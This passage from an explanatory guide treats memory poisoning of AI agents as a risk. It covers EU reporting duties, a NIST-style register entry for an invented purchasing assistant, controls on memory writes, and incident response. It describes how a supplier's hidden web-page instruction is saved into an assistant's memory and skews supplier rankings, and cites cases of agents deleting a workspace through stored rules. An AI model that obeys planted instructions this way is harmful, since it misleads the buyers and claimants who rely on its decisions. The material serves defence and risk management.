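Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to describing this harm. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses. A planted note alters outputs, so this general requirement covers it. The article then lists specific attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned model components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it does not mention poisoned memory.

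Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits as high-risk, and this includes the housing agent. Annex III does not list general purchasing, regardless of the value of the contracts.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. The provider is the organisation that developed the system, or had it developed, and put its name on it, which includes an office that built its own agent. An office that bought its agent must promptly tell the provider about a serious incident. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner for deaths and some other cases.

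A serious incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Indirect results count, so a caseworker's signature doesn't take the refusals outside the rule. The fundamental rights test is difficult to apply because a wrongful refusal breaks national benefits law but isn't automatically a breach of an EU obligation. The case for reporting would be strong if the false policy had singled out an ethnic group, and weaker if it had picked families at random. The incident would also be reportable if a family's health suffered seriously after it lost its home.

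None of this binds the benefits office yet. High-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply. Systems already in use at public authorities before those rules apply must comply by 2 August 2030.

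| | Purchasing firm | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Not reportable; the note concerns a company | Probably reportable now, to the authority and the families |
| DORA | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not high-risk | Covered once high-risk duties apply |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable | Possibly reportable once the duties apply, depending on the harm |

The purchasing firm should also check the EU's NIS2 directive before concluding that it has no reporting duty. The directive covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and some manufacturing, and an incident can be reportable if it causes severe financial loss. A loss of 114,000 euros does not seem severe, since it is about 0.24% of the 48 million that passes through the assistant each year. A firm that found the same note after three years might have to reconsider whether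 its loss was severe.

### How incident databases record these cases

Public databases may include cases that nobody has to report, and analysts often search them for evidence of how common a risk is. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one that draws on news coverage. Its entry on the promotional memory prompts is titled *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*.

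The entry's software-generated summary gives the number of companies involved as "over 50". Microsoft had counted 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, so the summary's figure probably comes from the number of prompts. An analyst who copied it would overstate the number of companies by more than 60%.

The classification is also doubtful. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The software classified the entry as an incident on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked real attempts. But Microsoft counted only attempts, not any resulting harm, so "hazard" fits the evidence better. The entry lists the types of harm as reputational and public interest, so a search for financial losses might miss it, even though Microsoft's own example was a company that commits millions to the wrong supplier.

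The database is still useful. Its entry correctly connects the attack to health and finance, and it can lead an analyst to Microsoft's original post. The OECD warns readers not to treat the information as its official view. The more serious limitation is that the database is built on news, so it misses incidents that go unreported. Newspapers might well cover 40 families who lost their housing support, but the purchasing firm has good reason to keep quiet about its contracts. A low count of bad purchases in the database is therefore almost no evidence of how often they happen.

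### Do the frameworks have a gap?

The argument that existing frameworks already cover distorted AI decisions is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. ISO's definition of integrity includes accuracy, the AI Act refers to altered outputs, and DORA's rules cover both inaccurate data and untrustworthy sources. The Respond function of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework includes estimating and confirming an incident's magnitude, which an analyst could reasonably read as the number of wrong decisions. General wording also lasts longer. If NIST had listed every known attack on agents in 2024, the list would already need replacing, and firms might have treated anything missing from it as safe.

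This reply works well for prevention, because a firm that applies the broad definition to its assistant's memory will look for false entries whether or not a framework includes the term "memory poisoning".

It works less well for what happens afterwards. NIST's examples for the magnitude outcome involve searching other systems for signs of the attacker, which suits malware but doesn't help find a bad contract. The May 2026 paper also goes from containing the agent to restoring it without reviewing what the agent had decided. Broad wording permits a review of past decisions, but a firm whose staff follow the examples will probably skip it. NIST could fix this with a sentence in the next draft, and a firm can add the step to its own playbook now.

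The limits on reporting are partly deliberate. EU lawmakers chose to protect people's data, financial stability, and health and fundamental rights, and a private firm that overpays for supplies threatens none of these. There seems little reason to report every bad purchase to a regulator. But because nobody collects the figures, the frequency of poisoning, already the weakest input in the firm's loss estimate, will remain a guess for purely commercial cases. The benefits office's present gap is mainly due to timing, because until December 2027 at the earliest, its duty to report depends on whether a false refusal in a claimant's file counts as altered personal data.

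## Writing the register entry and keeping it current

A firm with no duty to report a poisoned memory still needs its own record of the risk, because somebody has to fix the assistant and review the contracts. NIST has finalised updates to three guides in its IR 8286 series on risk registers. In the main guide, dated December 2025, Quinn and colleagues give each row of a register twelve fields: identifier, priority, description, category, likelihood, impact, exposure, response type, response cost, response details, owner and status.

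An organisation can add fields, or keep a longer "risk detail record" for each row so that the register itself stays short. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, provide a template for the detail record. An entry for a decision-integrity harm needs eight pieces of information, and the template has an obvious place for only two of them:

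| Information | What to write | Place in the detail record |
|---|---|---|
| Route | How the attacker's content reaches the system | Threat vector |
| Consequence | What people lose by relying on the decision | Primary adverse impact |
| Decision affected | The choice the system influences, and how often it comes up | None |
| Who relies on it | The person or program that acts on the decision | None |
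| Property violated | Usually integrity | None, though the category field could hold it |
| Measured distortion | The excess flip rate, its interval, the number of cases and the test date | None |
| Dwell time | The time from the bad write to its discovery | None |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the decision, and until when | None |

The decision and the consequence belong in the register row, where senior managers will see them. The rest can go in the detail record. The firm should also add a column for residual risk, which Quinn and colleagues tell analysts to fill in but leave out of their register template.

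### Rewriting a bad entry

Suppose the purchasing firm's register has this entry:

> AI memory poisoning, high.

A manager can't tell from an entry that lists only "memory poisoning" which system is at risk, what it decides or what the firm could lose. Under NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), risk managers should remove items that are attack methods, vulnerabilities or audit findings, after discussing them with the register's owner. Memory poisoning is an attack method, so a manager following this guidance could delete the firm's only record of the problem.

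Quinn and colleagues recommend writing the description as cause and effect. In their example, a criminal exploits a software flaw in a customer website and steals confidential data, which costs the company revenue and reputation. The purchasing risk fits the same pattern:

- **Cause:** A supplier hides an instruction in its web page, and the assistant can save what it reads there without a check.
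- **Event:** The assistant saves a note that this supplier is the trusted choice, and uses the note when it ranks offers.
- **Consequence:** Buyers sign contracts with a supplier they would not otherwise have chosen, and the firm pays more or gets worse terms.

The altered memory belongs under the event, and the consequence should describe what the firm loses.

The NIST examples are only partly helpful. In one, an insider changes a hospital's pharmacy records and a patient receives the wrong medication, which is a wrong action caused by altered data. In another, a flaw damages the integrity of a company's financial systems, but the stated result is an outage and extra work to check the records. An analyst who used that example as a model could easily forget to ask what the company had decided based on the bad figures.

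### The purchasing assistant's entry

The table below shows the entry after the firm has found the note and tested its effect, but before it has finished reviewing past contracts. Every figure, name and date is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PUR-07 |
| Priority | Moderate |
| Description | A supplier hides an instruction in its web page. The purchasing assistant saves it as a note and uses the note to rank offers, so buyers sign contracts with a supplier they would not otherwise have chosen. |
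| Category | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Likelihood | 0.2 events a year. This is a guess; the range is 0.05 to 1. |
| Impact | 114,000 euros per event |
| Exposure | 22,800 euros a year on average; range 5,700 to 114,000 |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response | Stop the assistant from saving text from suppliers' pages. Check its notes about suppliers every month. For contracts above 100,000 euros, have a buyer who has not seen the ranking compare the offers. |
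| Response cost | 11,000 euros a year |
| Residual risk | 7,600 euros a year if the monthly check works; no credit yet for the other measures |
| Owner | Head of purchasing, Anna Weber; her deputy as backup |
| Risk manager | Security lead, Paul Janssen |
| Status | Open; review of past contracts under way |
| Decision affected | Which supplier to recommend, 1,200 times a year, for contracts averaging 40,000 euros |
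| Who relies on it | Buyers, who act on about half of the changed recommendations |
| Route | Hidden instruction on a web page (AML.T0051.001), saved with the assistant's own memory tool |
| Property violated | Integrity (NISTAML.027) |
| Consequence | Higher prices or worse terms, with a mean loss of 4,000 euros on each affected contract |
| Measured distortion | Excess flip rate of 19 points (95% interval 12.9 to 25.1), from 200 cases tested on 9 November 2026 |
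| Dwell time | Three months |
| Reversibility | Complete until the buyer signs; afterwards it depends on the contract |
| Evidence | Preserved copy of the memory, write and retrieval logs, and the incident record |
| Next test | 9 February 2027, or sooner if the model, the memory software or the tools change |

The residual risk reflects only the effect of finding a note after one month instead of three. Blocking saves from suppliers' pages should also make poisoning rarer, but the firm has not yet tried to get past the block. It can test both measures by planting a harmless note on a page it controls, then seeing whether the assistant saves it and whether the next monthly check finds it.

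### Who should own the entry

The head of purchasing is a better owner for this risk than security staff because she can cancel a supplier's contract or tell buyers to stop using the assistant, and her budget bears the loss. Security staff can read the logs, repair the memory and restrict what the assistant saves, but they usually can't make those purchasing decisions.

NIST's guidance favours an owner from the business side in a case like this. The owner needs both accountability for the risk and the authority to manage it, and NIST gives the general manager of a business unit as an example. It also recommends recording both a role and a named person, since an entry that lists only a role can be left without an owner when staff change. Quinn and colleagues allow a separate risk manager to run the response, so security staff can have a formal role in the entry without being answerable for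 purchasing decisions.

The main objection to making the head of purchasing the risk owner is that she may not understand memory poisoning well enough to judge whether a defence works. Quinn and colleagues treat gaps in an owner's knowledge as a significant risk in themselves. Under joint ownership, each owner may assume that the other is reviewing the contracts, so it is safer to have one accountable owner and to write down what the other person must do. The security lead would have to give a list of affected recommendations to the head of purchasing, who would have to decide what to do about each contract.

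Choosing an owner is harder if several departments share one memory. No single department can repair it, so the manager responsible for the shared system should own the entry for the memory. Each department still needs an owner for its own decisions.

### When to split the entry

Two suppliers that plant similar notes can share one entry, because the decision, owner and response are the same. NIST tells risk managers to combine near-identical scenarios, but to keep the description specific when the likelihood or impact could differ. In its example, stolen patient records and stolen business plans may need different ratings even if the same malware took both.

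The firm should split the entry when poisoned memory affects a different kind of decision. Suppose the assistant also used its memory to fill in bank details on invoices. A false note could then cause the firm to pay a criminal. The finance department would own that risk, the loss per event would be different, and a second comparison of suppliers' offers would not prevent it. The two entries should refer to the same poisoning event so that nobody counts its frequency twice.

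Different responses are a weaker reason to split an entry. If one office mitigates a risk and another accepts it, NIST lets the combined register show either two rows or one row with both responses. Two rows are clearer here because the office that accepted the risk may still be relying on unchecked recommendations.

### Controls along the path

A control belongs in the entry only if it acts somewhere on the path from the supplier's page to the signed contract.

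| Point on the path | Control | What it does for the purchasing firm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Record each note's source and check it before saving | Marks the note as coming from a supplier, or blocks it | The check has to cover every write channel |
| Storage | Separate users' memories | Keeps one buyer's poisoned note away from the others | Staff lose some useful shared knowledge |
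| Retrieval | Check the source and age of each note before use | Leaves suppliers' claims out of the ranking | Fails if the source label is wrong |
| Decision | Have someone compare the offers independently | Catches a bad ranking before a buyer signs | Too expensive for every contract |
| Later | Set expiry dates and keep earlier versions | Limits dwell time and makes repair easier | Can't undo a signed contract |

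**Checks on memory writes.** According to Microsoft, 365 Copilot removes malicious instructions before it saves anything, and a second check compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted. No buyer asked the purchasing assistant to prefer a supplier, so a check like this should stop the planted note. Microsoft gives no success rates and describes the second check only for explicit writes, so a firm should ask its AI vendor how it checks notes that the software infers or summarises.

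AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends validating every path into memory, including tool results, messages from other agents, and the process that merges old entries. It warns against validating only what arrives through the public interface. The purchasing assistant would make this mistake if it screened buyers' messages but not the web pages it read.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends giving each user, session or team its own memory partition, with access rules outside the model that refuse requests for the wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten buyers each make 30 recommendations in three months. A note confined to one buyer's memory can affect only 30 of the 300. AWS accepts shared partitions if somebody designs and authorises them, so the firm could keep a common file of supplier facts that only approved staff can change.

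Microsoft recommends checking each memory for relevance, freshness and tampering before the system uses it. This gives the firm a second chance to stop a note that got through the first check. The assistant could still use a note from a supplier's page to answer a question about delivery times, but the software would leave it out of the ranking.

An expiry date is useful only if the software enforces it. In the supplier PDF example from Chen and colleagues, the agent saved the payment details but dropped their expiry date. Some systems "forget" by giving old entries less weight in searches. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that the right query can still retrieve those entries. A rarely used note about a supplier could therefore return when a buyer asks about that supplier's product.

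**Rollback.** AWS describes a memory service that marks outdated records as invalid and keeps them in an append-only history. Investigators can use that history to see what the memory contained on a particular day, such as the day a buyer signed a contract. Without it, they may have only the current records and an old backup.

There is some early evidence that provenance is worth the effort. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, reports a test with 30 poisoned entries and seven recovery procedures. The score rewards a procedure for removing poison, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison from coming back:

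$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

*E* measures how much poison the procedure removes, *U* how much useful memory it keeps, and *R* how well the memory resists the poison's return. Wiping everything scores zero because it makes *U* zero, and doing nothing also scores zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. A set of detectors that look for suspicious wording scored 0.036, because the false facts sounded plausible. The test is small, and the winning procedure uses the format's own provenance field, so the developers had an interest in the result. Still, the gap is very large and fits the earlier finding that command filters miss false statements.

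### What tamper detection catches

AWS recommends signing sensitive memories with a code that works like a checksum but also depends on a secret key. Someone who breaks into the database and edits a memory can't produce a matching code without the key, so the software will detect the change. The check also detects when a faulty program corrupts stored text. Signing each memory doesn't reveal deletions, but an append-only history can.

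Checking signatures when the agent reads its memory detects poisoning only if the attacker changes a note after the software has signed it, although AWS says that the check "catches poisoning attempts". The supplier's note was already false when the software signed it, so its signature is valid, and it passes a checksum for the same reason. AWS's broader advice is stronger, since the fourth of its five maturity levels combines signatures with validation on every write path. A firm that adopts only the signatures would still be exposed to notes like the supplier's.

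Some distorted memories would pass a source check too. *MemForm* (2026) tests agents that turn records of past work into general rules. In one case, a backup job reports a failure, but the storage system lists a new, unchecked backup in its only slot. The safe rule is to check that backup first, because rerunning the job could destroy it. The poisoned memory instead contains the rule "rerun the job", drawn from records of times when a rerun worked. Every record is true, but the selection is misleading, and neither a signature nor an accurate source label on each record would show that. The firm would have to test the rule against cases where the right answer is known.

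### After a poisoned note turns up

Deleting the note stops it influencing new recommendations, but the contracts that buyers signed because of it remain in force. Deleting it too soon can destroy the evidence needed to find those contracts.

1. Copy the memory, its earlier versions and all the logs. Then quarantine the note, which means keeping it as evidence but excluding it from searches.
2. Find the first bad write.
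3. List the decisions that the note or its copies could have affected.
4. Run those requests again with clean memory.
5. Correct the decisions that change.
6. Rescore the risk and update the entry.

Deleted text often survives in places that staff don't check. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that one version of the memory software mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Backups and unused parts of a database can also hold copies. These copies are useful evidence for an investigator, but restoring the wrong one will bring the deleted text back.

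The note that staff discover may be a copy of an earlier one, which makes the first write harder to find. In a test for *Forget the Lineage*, the software wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, so a search for the supplier's exact words could miss a paraphrase. Microsoft records each memory update in the customer's audit logs, where analysts can combine it with other security records, such as clicks on a suspicious link. Microsoft describes a complete trail, from the source to the memory to its later effects, as a goal, so a firm should check which parts its own product records.

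With good records, investigators can work backwards from the bad action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent deletes its user's workspace. The records link the delete command to a stored "maintenance rule", and that rule to the outside text that contained it. If the firm has only snapshots of the memory, it can compare those from before and after a suspect session, a method that *MemoryDojo* uses to find the entries that first contained planted text. The comparison should cover old entries that the session changed as well as new ones. If the firm has neither logs nor snapshots, a tool like *MemAudit* can rank the stored memories by how much each seems to contribute to the bad behaviour and how unusual it looks beside the others. The ranking gives investigators a place to start, but it doesn't prove who wrote a given memory.

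The best way to list the affected decisions is from retrieval logs, which show the recommendations that used the note or anything derived from it. A recommendation isn't suspect merely because it came after the note. Without those logs, the firm has to list every recommendation made in the supplier's categories since the last clean backup.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates part of this work. It follows recorded links from a bad memory to the claims, plans and new memories that depended on it, keeps anything that has independent support, and reruns only what the final answer needs. In 150 test cases, it produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, against 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judges what to repair. But the failure also returned more often when the agent used the repaired memory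 again, with a recurrence rate of 26.6% against 12.1%.

The method repairs only the latest answer, so it would not correct three months of earlier purchasing recommendations. It also can't reverse an action outside the system, such as a signed contract.

When the firm reruns the requests, it should use the prices and offers the assistant saw at the time, since a new price could change the ranking by itself. If the 300 recommendations from the dwell period resemble the cases in the invented test, about 69 will change in a single clean rerun (300 × 0.23). About 12 would have changed by chance (300 × 0.04). The firm can rerun the 69 several more times and begin with those that consistently move away from the supplier. One rerun will also miss some distorted decisions, so the firm should rerun the requests for the largest contracts several times, even if the first rerun shows no change.

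**Correcting decisions.** The head of purchasing then has to decide what to do about each affected contract. She might cancel it, renegotiate the price, or keep it because the supplier has performed well. The entry should record her reason, particularly if she does nothing. In the invented benefits case, staff would have to reopen the 40 refused claims and pay any money owed. They shouldn't wait for the technical investigation to finish before restoring support to families at risk of losing their homes.

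The purchasing firm must also check that no copy of the note survives. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes an agent that stores a code and later includes it in a summary, where it stays readable after the original record is deleted. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, that benchmark compares agents that saw the deleted information with agents that never did. The firm can do the same by giving test requests to the repaired assistant and to a copy that never read the supplier's page. It should start both in new sessions, because old plans and cached text may still contain the note.

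The firm can now rescore the entry, replacing some of its estimates with the actual dwell time, the number of changed contracts and the loss on each. The frequency estimate also needs revisiting. If the assistant had been in use for two years (again an invented figure) and this was the only poisoning event, the simplest estimate would be 0.5 events a year instead of 0.2. But with only one event, a 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 2.8 a year, so the firm has good reason to keep a wide range in the entry.

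### Keeping the entry current

The firm can close the incident once it has repaired the memory and dealt with the affected contracts, but it should keep the risk open for as long as another supplier could do the same thing. Quinn and colleagues advise reviewing risks each year and archiving those with documented evidence that the risk has gone away or that its controls have worked over time. They also advise checking the archive for risks that have re-emerged. For example, the firm could archive the entry if it stopped its assistant from saving anything, but it would need to restore the entry if a software update turned memory back on.

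Between reviews, the owner needs figures that give some warning. Quinn and colleagues distinguish indicators of a possible attack from audits of past events. For the purchasing assistant, the number of attempts to save text from suppliers' pages is an early sign. A sudden rise in one supplier's share of first places comes later, but may still appear before most of the contracts are signed. AWS suggests alarms for attempts to read another user's memory and for unusually frequent writes by one agent. Neither would catch a single planted note, so the firm shouldn't assume the memory is clean just because no alarm has gone off.

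An entry that has stopped being useful often shows one of these signs:

- **It names no decision.** Nobody can estimate the loss or choose an owner from "AI assistant compromised".
- **It has no test date.** A flip rate from before the last model update may no longer apply.
- **Its control doesn't touch the route.** Encrypting the memory protects it from thieves, but the assistant will still save whatever the supplier's page tells it to.
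- **Its alerts reach nobody.** AWS lists this as a common problem. The system logs every change to memory, and staff read the logs only after an incident.
- **Its access rules date from the launch.** The assistant may since have gained new tools and new places to save text.
- **Somebody closed it when they deleted the note.** The entry should show how many past decisions staff reviewed, how many changed, and what the owner did about them.
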